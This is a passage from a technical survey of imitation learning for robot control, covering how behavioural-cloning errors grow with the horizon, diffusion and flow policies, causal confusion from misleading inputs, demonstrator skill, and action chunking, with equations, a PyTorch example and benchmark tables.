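summed over all possible trajectories. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common.

The argument starts from the log loss. As the derivation of behavioural cloning showed, minimising the log loss over single actions is the same as finding the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. Standard theory for this kind of estimate then limits the distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's. In the form given by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, the limit is

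D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. A neural network has infinitely many settings, but a similar bound holds with a measure of the network's flexibility in place of log |Π|. The horizon does not appear.

The next step converts this distance into a cost. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let L be the probability that the learner would take every one of the expert's actions along a given expert trajectory. Averaging over the expert's trajectories, D² = 2(1 − E[√L]), and the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point is 1 − E[L]. Since 1 − L = (1 − √L)(1 + √L), which is at most 2(1 − √L), the probability of a departure is at most D². If the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and R, a departure can add at most R:

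J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ R × D² ≤ 2R log(|Π|/δ)/n

For example, with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the probability of a departure is at most 3.4%, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the general argument uses D instead of D², so the bound rises to 18%.

The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. With a separate network for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to T, so the result depends on the horizon again. It also depends on R, the maximum total cost of an episode. If an episode is scored once, as a success or a failure, R is 1 and the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the horizon. If every step can cost 1, then R = T and the extra cost grows linearly with the horizon.

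This is consistent with the quadratic bound. The sum of the per-step error rates, Tε, is roughly the probability that the policy departs from the expert at some point in the episode. If the number of demonstrations limits that probability, ε has to fall as 1/T, and T²ε grows only linearly with T.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They trained learners with different numbers of demonstrations and different episode lengths. On Walker2d, the gap between learner and expert did not depend on episode length. On BeamRider, it shrank slightly as episodes became longer, perhaps because each demonstration held more labelled frames. The experts in both tasks were neural networks, whose behaviour another network can represent far more easily than a person's.

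Foster and colleagues also proved that without further assumptions about the policy class, an interactive expert cannot improve on cloning with log loss. Suppose that one drive in a hundred takes place in fog, where the driver must dip the headlights, and each step on full beam incurs a penalty of 1. A set of 100 demonstrations has a 37% chance of containing no fog. A learner that instead makes 100 drives with the expert beside it has the same 37% chance of never encountering fog. In either case, the learner may later incur the penalty at every step of a foggy drive, even though dipping the headlights once would prevent any further penalty.

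This describes the worst case. On the track, an interactive expert would help a great deal, because the learner visits the verge and the expert never does. In the fog example, however, neither the learner nor the expert can choose to visit the state that matters.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

A policy class is misspecified if it does not contain the expert's policy. This can happen because the network is too small or because the expert uses information that the learner does not receive. When the demonstrations come from people, the policy class is probably always misspecified to some degree, because a person remembers earlier events and sees things that the cameras miss.

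Misspecification can make errors grow with the horizon even when the learner never meets an unfamiliar state. Suppose an operator drives a robot down a corridor, going forward at every step in 99% of the demonstrations. In the other 1%, the operator is testing the controls and picks "forward" or "left" at random at each step. The learner can only fit one fixed probability of turning left. A probability near zero would reproduce the normal drives almost perfectly at any length, but log loss is lowest at 0.005, the overall fraction of left turns. The robot then completes a 10-step drive without turning in 95% of attempts, but a 200-step drive in only 37%. More demonstrations do not help, because 0.005 is already the correct overall fraction.

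The log loss has this effect because it adds up errors over steps. Each unusual demonstration contributes 200 badly predicted actions, and the learner imitates the normal drives slightly less well in order to give those actions a higher probability. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the problem is general. With log loss, the learner's D² can be larger than that of the best policy in the class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to T. If the class includes policies that give some of the expert's actions a probability of zero, the factor can be infinite, because a single such action makes the log loss infinite.

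A smoothed version of the log loss keeps the factor roughly proportional to T, but training then requires the probability that the expert gave to each action. No method that minimises a sum of per-step losses can guarantee slower growth than this, even with an interactive expert. An estimator that compares candidate policies over whole trajectories keeps the factor constant, but it requires solving a nested minimisation and maximisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, for a simple class of linear models and under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every fixed power of T. That does not rule out growth in proportion to, say, the square root of T. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies how small an efficient algorithm can make the factor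 if it must return a policy from the original class.

These are worst cases, and experiments have to show whether they matter in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts for three simulated tasks: a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. The experts received the simulator's exact state, while the learners received only the three latest observations. The learners therefore lacked information the experts used, which made the problem misspecified by design.

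Song and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and ran each setting five times. They rescaled each episode's total reward to between 0 and 1, then divided the gap in reward between learner and expert by the average error in predicting actions. As the horizon grows, this ratio would stay constant for a car that someone puts back on the track after each slip, but would rise for a car that stays off the track. The ratio rose strongly for behavioural cloning and less strongly for DAgger.

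Foster and colleagues had found that the horizon had almost no effect in similar tasks, where the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues concluded that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of compounding errors than having too few demonstrations. The comparison gives this conclusion some support, but the two studies also differed in other ways, including their tasks and what the learners observed. A single experiment that changed only the learner's access to the state would be stronger evidence.

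Song and colleagues' theory suggests how missing information could add up. They constructed a case in which a sensor gives the learner a misleading reading with probability δ at each step, and the environment changes at random, so earlier observations carry little information about the present. In this case, even the best possible learner departs from the expert over T steps with a probability that grows in proportion to δT, however many past observations it receives. When the environment is deterministic, the learner can combine observations over time, and the error of an ideal learner with full memory stays proportional to δ at any horizon.

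### Continuous actions

The arguments so far depend on how often the learner picks exactly the expert's action. This measure works for game buttons or words, but a good learner predicting a steering angle might be 0.1 degrees off at every step and never match the expert exactly.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, made this precise with a simple regression problem. A learner sees n exact values of an unknown function between 0 and 1, with slope at most 1. It can learn the function to within about 1/n, yet the probability that its prediction is exactly right at a new point can be zero. Both the T²ε bound and the Hellinger bound are then useless, because the probability of a departure is 1. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible, but the rounding error can grow during the rollout.

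The outcome depends instead on whether a small error grows or shrinks. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems that look safe in this respect, because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state. Even so, in some families of these problems, the learner can predict the expert's actions with a small error e, but every smooth, simple policy has a task loss over T steps of at least about 1.05^T × e in one of the systems. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. A policy is "simple" here if it depends only on the current state and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. The growth stops at a ceiling, which is lower if policies are allowed to be steeper or more sharply curved.

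The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. In one version, each has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the policy chooses u₁ and u₂:

System 1: next x₁ = 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁, next x₂ = −0.75x₁ + u₂

System 2: next x₁ = −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁, next x₂ = u₂

All the informative demonstrations start with x₁ = 0. Each system's expert then chooses u₁ = −0.75x₂ and u₂ = 0, which keeps x₁ at zero. The recordings therefore look the same in both systems and never show how either expert would respond if x₁ were not zero.

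A learner that copies this behaviour has u₁ = a·x₁ − 0.75x₂ for some number a, which it must guess. The x₂ terms cancel, so each step multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + a in System 1 and by −0.875 + a in System 2. An error shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The two multipliers are 2.375 apart and that interval is only 2 wide, so no choice of a shrinks errors in both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives multipliers of 1.1875 and −1.1875, so an error in x₁ grows about a thousandfold in 40 steps in either system.

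System 1 is stable without control because x₂ pushes x₁ back towards zero, but the learner cancels that push when it copies the expert's u₁. The instability comes from combining the system with an imperfect copy of its expert.

Something must still move x₁ away from zero. To do this, Simchowitz and colleagues added a second region of starting states, where the expert's action follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate. The learner's error at the first step becomes the initial error in x₁.

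The argument applies however the learner uses the demonstrations, including in cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment, and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards. It assumes that the learner does not know the system's dynamics. A designer who knew them could allow only policies that keep the system stable.

### Ways to avoid exponential growth

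If the demonstrations include states where x₁ is not zero, the learner can see how the expert responds and no longer has to guess a. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction, the expert keeps the system stable, and the training error is small. Noise in the expert's commands can provide this spread, and Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose.

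A more complex policy can also help. In a one-coordinate system, the next x might be either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, without the learner knowing which. A policy u = kx fails in at least one case, because 1.5 + k and −1.5 + k cannot both lie between −1 and 1. A policy with memory can use the result of one action to determine the sign and then cancel the error. Even without memory, a policy can alternate between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x. One of these actions sets x to zero, and the error at most triples before then.

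Choosing between these two actions by coin toss at each step also usually works. Half of the tosses remove the error and the other half triple it, so large errors are possible but increasingly rare. The size of the random part of the action depends on x, so the policy is not simple in the sense of the theorem. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that diffusion policies, whose randomness can also vary with the state, may benefit in a related way even when the expert does the task in only one way.

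In a simulation of the difficult stable system, rollouts from ordinary cloning got worse during training even as the validation loss fell. A diffusion policy did better, and action chunking, which carries out several predicted actions in a row, avoided exponential growth in error. Random commands that ignored the demonstrations produced larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and over longer rollouts the random commands beat every learned policy. Because the system was built to be hard for imitation, this ranking is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on ordinary robots.

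If the system is unstable without control, well-spread demonstrations still prevent the error from growing exponentially, but a more complex policy may not. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that without such demonstrations, the error can grow as 2^T over a horizon of T steps, up to the maximum possible cost, whatever form the policy takes. The proof requires a system with enough dimensions, but the number required grows only logarithmically with T.

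Errors do not always grow exponentially when actions are continuous. Foster and colleagues found no growth with the horizon in Walker2d, which has continuous joint commands. But small errors do often grow in learned policies. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) followed errors from individual states, both when the policy completed its planned actions and when it replanned at each step. States in which the error clearly shrank were uncommon, and growth was common where the measurements were precise enough to give a rate. The growth levelled off over longer windows, so a high rate just after an error does not mean that the error keeps growing for the whole episode.

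On many robots, how much errors grow also depends on the low-level controller. The policy outputs target positions, and the controller moves each joint towards its target with a force that depends on the controller's stiffness and damping. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) derives bounds on the probability of failure for such robots. The bounds are tightest for a soft, heavily damped controller and loosest for a stiff, lightly damped one. An engineer who compares controller settings by validation loss alone can therefore choose the wrong ones.

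### Which result applies to which task

The relevant theory depends on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. For discrete actions, the next question is whether the learner has the information and capacity to reproduce the expert. For continuous actions, it is whether the demonstrations show how the expert corrects small deviations.

| Setting | How the extra cost can grow with the horizon T | Source |
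|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, with a fixed error rate ε in the expert's states | At most T²ε | Ross and Bagnell |
| Discrete actions, log loss, shared parameters, and an expert the learner can represent | Not at all if the total cost is bounded; linearly if every step can cost 1 | Foster and colleagues |
| The same, but the learner cannot represent the expert | Log loss can multiply the best policy's D² by a factor that grows at least linearly | Rohatgi and colleagues |
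| Continuous actions, a stable system with unknown dynamics, and a smooth, simple policy | Exponentially in the worst case | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, well-spread demonstrations and an expert that keeps the system stable | Polynomially | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, an unstable system with unknown dynamics, and demonstrations that are not well spread | Exponentially in the worst case, for any policy | Simchowitz and colleagues |

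A program that copies another program's moves in a board game can meet the conditions for horizon-independent learning. A robot arm that copies a person usually cannot, because its actions are continuous and the person sees and remembers more than the learner does. The exponential results describe what can happen to such an arm but do not predict its failure rate. An engineer can measure the growth directly by running the policy over different horizons and plotting the total cost for each.

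## Fitting human demonstrations: conflicting actions, misleading inputs and action sequences

Many of the experts in the experiments so far were scripts or trained networks, which are easier to imitate than people. Two drivers may pass the same obstacle on different sides, and a driver may wait at an empty junction for reasons the cameras don't record. A network trained with squared error on single frames fits both kinds of behaviour poorly.

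### Averaging conflicting actions

Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead. Half of the demonstrators steer −1 (left) and half steer +1 (right). If the network predicts a single action a for this view, its average squared error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The squared error is lowest at a = 0, which drives into the obstacle. Steering fully left or right, as every demonstrator did, gives twice the loss. Absolute error does not solve the problem, because every action between −1 and 1 then has the same average error. More data does not help either, since 0 is already the exact mean.

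One remedy is to divide the steering range into bins and train a classifier with the cross-entropy loss. The classifier learns to give the leftmost and rightmost bins a probability of one half each, and the program draws one of them at random. With 20 bins, the steering can change only in steps of 0.1. An arm with seven action dimensions and 20 bins in each would have 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, possible actions, so programs often classify each dimension separately. Drawing each dimension's action separately can, however, combine one demonstrator's steering with another's speed.

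A mixture of Gaussians keeps the actions continuous:

π_θ(a | s) = Σₖ wₖ(s) N(a; μₖ(s), σₖ(s)²)

The network outputs a weight, a mean and a standard deviation for each component, and training minimises −log π_θ(a | s). Two components with weights of ½ and means of −1 and 1 fit the obstacle example. The engineer has to choose the number of components in advance, which is hard for a task such as folding a shirt, where the number of possible methods is unknown.

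With either remedy, the program draws a new action at every step. Until the car has visibly moved to one side, each draw is as likely to go left as right. The chance that five draws in a row go the same way is only 1 in 16, so the car may waver until it hits the obstacle.

### Diffusion policies

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, borrowed a method from image generation, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture. Their network turns noise into an action that suits the current observation. For each recorded observation o and action a, training has three steps:

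1. Pick a noise level k at random from 1 to K, and draw noise ε from a standard Gaussian.
2. Blend the two: a_k = √ᾱ_k · a + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε. The number ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last, where a_K is almost pure noise.
3. Give the network o, a_k and k, and let it predict ε. The loss is ‖ε − ε_θ(o, a_k, k)‖².

To choose an action, the program starts with pure noise and works down from k = K to k = 1:

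a_{k−1} = (a_k − β_k · ε_θ(o, a_k, k) / √(1 − ᾱ_k)) / √(1 − β_k) + √β_k · z

Here β_k sets how much noise level k adds, ᾱ_k is the product of (1 − β) over all levels up to k, and z is fresh Gaussian noise, which the last step leaves out. In PyTorch, with levels numbered from 0:

```python
K = 100
beta = torch.linspace(0.001, 0.2, K)
abar = torch.cumprod(1 - beta, dim=0)

def diffusion_loss(net, obs, act):
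    k = torch.randint(0, K, (len(act),))
    eps = torch.randn_like(act)
    ab = abar[k][:, None]
    noisy = ab.sqrt() * act + (1 - ab).sqrt() * eps
    return ((net(obs, noisy, k) - eps) ** 2).mean()

@torch.no_grad()
def sample(net, obs, act_dim):
    a = torch.randn(len(obs), act_dim)
    for k in reversed(range(K)):
        eps = net(obs, a, torch.full((len(obs),), k))
        a = (a - beta[k] / (1 - abar[k]).sqrt() * eps) / (1 - beta[k]).sqrt()
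        if k > 0:
            a = a + beta[k].sqrt() * torch.randn_like(a)
    return a
```

`diffusion_loss` replaces the mean squared error in the earlier training loop. A TensorFlow version needs `tf.gather(abar, k)` in place of `abar[k]`, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

The policy avoids the obstacle even though the loss is still a squared error, because the network averages over the actions that could have produced the noisy value it sees. In the obstacle example, the best guess of the clean action behind a noisy value x is tanh(√ᾱ · x / (1 − ᾱ)). For x = 0.2, this is 0.07 under heavy noise (ᾱ = 0.1) and 0.96 under light noise (ᾱ = 0.9). Early steps therefore hardly favour either side, and later steps pull the sample towards whichever side it has drifted to.

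Running the network 100 times for each decision is slow, so Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster sampling rule with 10 steps, which took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Over 15 tasks, their policies improved on the best earlier methods by 46.9% on average. On a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block into place and then move clear, the diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of attempts, a recurrent network with a Gaussian mixture in 20%, and a third method in none.

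These comparisons changed several things at once, because the diffusion policies also predicted sequences of actions, used newer network designs and commanded positions where the older methods commanded velocities. In one simulated task, a script pushed two blocks into two squares in a random order, so the demonstrations did conflict. The Gaussian mixture moved both blocks in 1% of rollouts, and a diffusion policy built on a transformer did so in 94%. A diffusion policy built on a convolutional network did so in only 11%, so the choice of network mattered a lot even in this task.

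### Do trained policies keep several options open?

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, separated these factors by comparing flow policies with the same networks trained by plain regression, with the noise input set to zero. Flow policies are closely related to diffusion policies and learn a direction of travel from noise to action. Across 28 benchmarks, they were more than 5% better than regression on only a handful of tasks, all of which needed high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

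Pan and colleagues then looked for separate clusters, or modes, in the actions of the trained flow policies. They chose states where two options seemed equally good, such as when the robot could approach a T-shaped block from either side, and sampled many actions in each state. The actions always formed a single cluster. However, Chi and colleagues had shown a diffusion policy going round the same kind of block on either side, so a trained policy can have two modes.

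Averaging the samples should make a policy with two modes fail, as it does in the obstacle example. When Pan and colleagues averaged 64 samples before each action, the success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on the block task, from 99% to 97% in a simulated kitchen, and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang, the frame-assembly task from Mandlekar and colleagues' benchmark. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) also found no significant sign of several modes in the diffusion policies they trained.

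A likely reason is that a few hundred demonstrations with detailed observations almost never contain two different actions for nearly the same input. Regression policies can learn to go left from one position and right from another a few millimetres away, too. In the kitchen, regression policies completed the tasks in as many different orders as flow policies did.

To remove conflicts altogether, Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations from a trained policy that always took the same action in the same state. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, so conflicting actions cannot be the whole explanation. But the gap was less than half the 20 points seen on the original human data (78% to 58%), so hidden conflicts in the human demonstrations may explain some of flow's advantage there. The new data also came from a flow policy, which may have made it easier to fit.

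Pan and colleagues reproduced most of the remaining advantage with a two-step regression policy. The first step predicts the action from the observation. During training, the second step receives the observation and a blend of 90% recorded action and 10% noise, and predicts the action again. When the robot runs, the first prediction replaces the recorded action and the noise is set to zero. On Libero-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, this policy succeeded in 82.2% of rollouts, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Adding noise without the second step did no better than regression, and the second step without noise did worse. All the main methods had the same validation loss. They attribute the difference in success to behaviour in unfamiliar states, where the two-step and flow policies produce actions more like the recorded ones.

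An engineer should therefore try regression with a modern network before taking on the extra computation of diffusion. If the same observation calls for two different actions, though, regression will still average them.

### Inputs that predict the action without causing it

A network can also fit the demonstrations well by relying on the wrong input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the second network's images, the dashboard is covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

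Training rewards this mistake because the rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver's action on almost every frame. Suppose the driver brakes for two seconds, filmed at 30 frames a second, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule is wrong on the first braking frame and on the first frame after the driver releases the pedal, but right on the 59 frames in between and whenever the driver is cruising. On the road, however, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that follows this rule never starts braking.

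De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. The pedestrian causes the driver to brake, while the light comes on because the driver braked a moment earlier. Braking and the light occur together in both the training and held-out recordings, so the validation loss looks fine, but the correlation no longer holds when the learner's own actions control the light. Giving a learner more information can therefore make it worse, which rarely happens in ordinary supervised learning.

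To test this, they added the previous action to the observations in five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with and without this addition. The networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network given the previous action had a lower validation loss but also a lower score.

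A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite, had the same pattern without any planted hint. The only difference between the two learners was whether they received the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
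| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The car's past positions show what the driver has just been doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. A network that copies the previous action scores well in validation but misses the moments when the driver does something different. In a related failure, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stationary car stays stationary, so the car never pulls away from a stop.

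The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. For n inputs, a mask G of n zeros and ones switches each input on or off, and the policy is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where X ⊙ G is the list of inputs with the masked ones set to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can tell a masked input from one that happens to be zero. Training draws a new mask at random for each example. With ten inputs, this produces 1,024 policies in a single network, and some of them ignore the brake light.

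The learner cannot tell from the recordings which mask is right, so it needs new evidence. If an expert is available, the program collects the states in which the masked policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. De Haan and colleagues report that this takes orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger. If no expert is available, the program runs policies with different masks, records their total rewards, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each input helps. This version needs a reward, which many users of imitation learning do not have. Both versions also need inputs that correspond to separate facts about the world, which the pixels in a camera image do not.

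Another approach randomly hides only the suspicious inputs during training, so that the network cannot depend on them. De Haan and colleagues found their own method significantly better in their experiments, but neither method has become a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists more recent cases, such as robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. Each case has so far needed its own fix or laborious questioning of an expert.

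Most designers of robot policies avoid the problem by giving the policy only the last one or two frames. This prevents it from copying a long-standing habit, but also leaves out how long the person has been waiting.

### Demonstrators of mixed skill

Robomimic, a 2021 benchmark by Mandlekar and colleagues, is the standard source of data for measuring how much a demonstrator's skill matters. It has 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator and, for four of the five tasks, another 300 from people of mixed skill. Later researchers have trained newer policies on both sets. The table gives success rates on Square (the nut task) and Transport (the hammer task). All the policies received exact object positions.

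| Policy | Square, experienced | Square, mixed | Transport, experienced | Transport, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with Gaussian mixture (Chi and colleagues) | 73% | 59% | 47% | 20% |
| Convolutional diffusion policy (Chi and colleagues) | 93% | 82% | 82% | 46% |
| Diffusion policy, one action at a time (Lazzati and colleagues) | 69% | 43% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Diffusion policy, several actions at a time (Lazzati and colleagues) | 85% | 75% | 13% | 5% |

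The first row shows Mandlekar and colleagues' own method, which Chi and colleagues retrained with slightly better results than the original. Every policy did worse on the mixed data, even though it contained 50% more demonstrations. Better methods have reduced this drop but not eliminated it. On Square, carrying out several actions at a time cut the drop from 26 points to 10.

Chi and colleagues found that a bug had limited their tests on these tasks to 22 starting positions instead of 50, so differences of a few points in their rows mean little. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of lower skill from the effect of variety, because the mixed group was less skilled and also contained more people, each with their own way of holding the nut. Training on demonstrations from several equally skilled operators would show the effect of variety alone.

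### Action chunks and ACT

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) for a pair of low-cost robot arms. A transformer network takes the current camera images and joint positions and predicts the next k actions, called a chunk. Training minimises the absolute error over the whole chunk. To handle differences between demonstrations, a second network compresses each recorded chunk into a short code for its style, which the first network takes as an extra input. A penalty keeps these codes close to a standard Gaussian. When the robot runs, there is no recorded chunk, so the program sets the code to zero.

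The simplest way to use a chunk is to carry out all k actions and then look again. ACT can also predict a new chunk at every step. By then, several earlier chunks contain a prediction for the present moment, and the program takes their weighted average:

a_t = Σᵢ wᵢ a_t⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−m·i)

The oldest prediction has i = 0 and so the greatest weight. With four predictions and m = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22, so the oldest prediction gets 46% of the total and the newest gets 10%. The arm moves smoothly but responds slowly to new observations. Averaging also brings back the obstacle problem. If an older chunk steers left and a newer one steers right, the car goes straight ahead.

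Chi and colleagues instead carry out the first part of each chunk without averaging. Carrying out eight actions worked best on most of their tasks. With shorter sequences, the policy tended to jitter between options or get stuck in pauses, and with longer ones it reacted too slowly.

Nearly every large robot policy since then has used action chunks, although this means the robot can act for up to a second on an old observation. Elsewhere in robotics, controllers usually perform best when they use new measurements as quickly as possible.

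### Three explanations for the benefit of chunks

Lazzati and colleagues tested the usual explanations with diffusion policies that predict 20 actions. The same trained network can act as a chunked policy, which carries out ten actions before taking a new observation, or as a single-step policy, which carries out only the first. It can also act as a delayed policy, which makes a new prediction at every step but carries out the action it predicted for the current step several steps earlier. Most of the experiments used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each.

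**Temporal consistency.** On this view, people's actions depend on one another, so the policy has to produce them as a connected sequence. Lazzati and colleagues did find that people react to more than the present. The network predicted held-out human actions better from an observation ten steps old than from the current one.

Pauses in human demonstrations are one reason a delayed policy can work better than a single-step policy. In a drawer-opening task, the person reaches the handle and stops for several steps before pulling. A single-step policy receives the same image throughout the pause, so it can only learn to start pulling with some fixed probability at each step. A delayed policy can use an earlier image, from when the arm was still approaching, to determine that the pause is over.

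Connected sequences were not necessary, however. Delayed policies, which choose each action separately, did at least as well as chunked ones on Libero-90. In a more direct test, Lazzati and colleagues kept the schedule of a ten-action chunk but drew each action from a separate sample. Success stayed at 75.2% on Tool Hang and rose from 89.2% to 93.5% on Libero-90.

Fewer decisions don't seem to explain the benefit of chunking, even though a policy that uses an observation only every tenth step makes a tenth as many decisions and should have fewer chances to compound errors. Delayed policies decide at every step and still match chunked ones on Libero-90. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, for smooth and deterministic systems, delayed and chunked policies have the same upper bound on compounding error. When the actions are target positions that the robot reaches almost at once, the performance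 gap from the expert can grow as T²ε for a single-step policy, and as T²ε/k for a policy with chunks or a delay of k steps. Chunked and delayed policies both gain because they use older observations, made before the robot had drifted as far from the expert's path.

Predicting 20 actions might teach the network more about the task than predicting one. It did when the policy carried out only the first action of each prediction. But with a delay of five steps, training on whole chunks gave no meaningful advantage over training on just the one delayed action.

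### Old and new observations together

If looking back explained everything, delayed policies would match chunked ones on robomimic as well. They did not. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Task | Single-step | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay | Averaged | Five networks, chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 90.6 |
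| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 88.3 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 41.5 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 | 87.6 |

Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunk acts as an ensemble, a group of models whose different errors partly cancel out. Within a ten-action chunk, the first action relies on a fresh observation and the last on one nine steps old, so the policy uses ten different relationships between observation and action, while a policy with a fixed delay uses only one. To test this, they randomly chose a delay of zero to nine steps before every action. This restored most of the performance lost with the fixed delay, including 20 of the 24 points lost on Tool Hang.

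The "averaged" column fits the explanation less well. In this version, the program takes the plain average of the ten predictions for the present moment, as a standard ensemble would. These averages predicted human actions in held-out demonstrations better than chunks did, yet the program succeeded in only 42.2% of Tool Hang rollouts when it used them. Mixing delays clearly helps, but cancelling prediction errors cannot be the main reason on that task.

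Training five networks from different random starting weights gave the best result on every task in the table. The gain was largest on Transport, though the baseline policy there was weak. Chi and colleagues' diffusion policies averaged over 80% on the same task with more elaborate networks, so improving the architecture may be more efficient than training five copies of a simple one.

Lazzati and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of three tasks with a real robot arm, such as taking bread out of a toaster. Single-step policies did poorly, delayed policies did better, and random delays matched or beat chunks. All these experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies could not replace chunks unless the program treated five actions as one unit. People correct their movements only a few times a second, so neighbouring actions at this higher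 rate belong to the same movement, and consistency between them matters.

### Stability, memory and the amount of data

Chunks also help when the expert has no memory and never pauses. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without control.

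In the two systems from the exponential lower bound, errors grew because the learner had to guess how to correct x₁ at every step. During a chunk, the commands do not respond to x₁, so the error follows the system's own dynamics, and about 7% of it remains after 20 steps in either system. Each new chunk can introduce another error, but that error also shrinks.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because of their low-level controllers. For systems that don't, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's commands while recording. In their tests on a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

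Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that memory usually matters more than stability. They trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from the last two frames, and varied how many the robot carried out before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate number in all four simulated tasks. With experts that acted only on information available to the policy, success was highest at one action and fell almost steadily as the number increased.

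For a furniture task, in which the robot screws a leg into a table top, they also modified a memoryless script to behave more like a person, pausing for a hidden number of steps and sometimes repeating its alignment movements. The best number of actions to execute between observations rose again. Policies that took a new observation at every step would repeatedly align the leg without ever inserting it, because two frames did not show how many times they had already tried.

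If chunks compensate for missing memory, a policy with enough memory should not need them. With 200 human demonstrations of the furniture task, six actions at a time worked best when the policy saw two frames, but the best number fell to one or two when it saw 16 or 20. The long histories did not cause the copying that de Haan and colleagues had warned about, at least not badly enough to cancel the benefit. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to larger data sets and better networks. One of their changes was to add a separate image encoder for recent frames and hide its output at random during training, so that the policy had to use the older frames too.

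Policies with long histories need more data. When trained on 200 demonstrations from the script with human habits, they still did poorly if their input included nearly every step. With 1,000 demonstrations they reached 93.2%, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, a policy using eight frames and two actions at a time succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. The best two-frame policy succeeded in 15, and twelve frames did no better. With 20 attempts each, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the pattern was the same in a second task, sliding a paper slip into a small bag.

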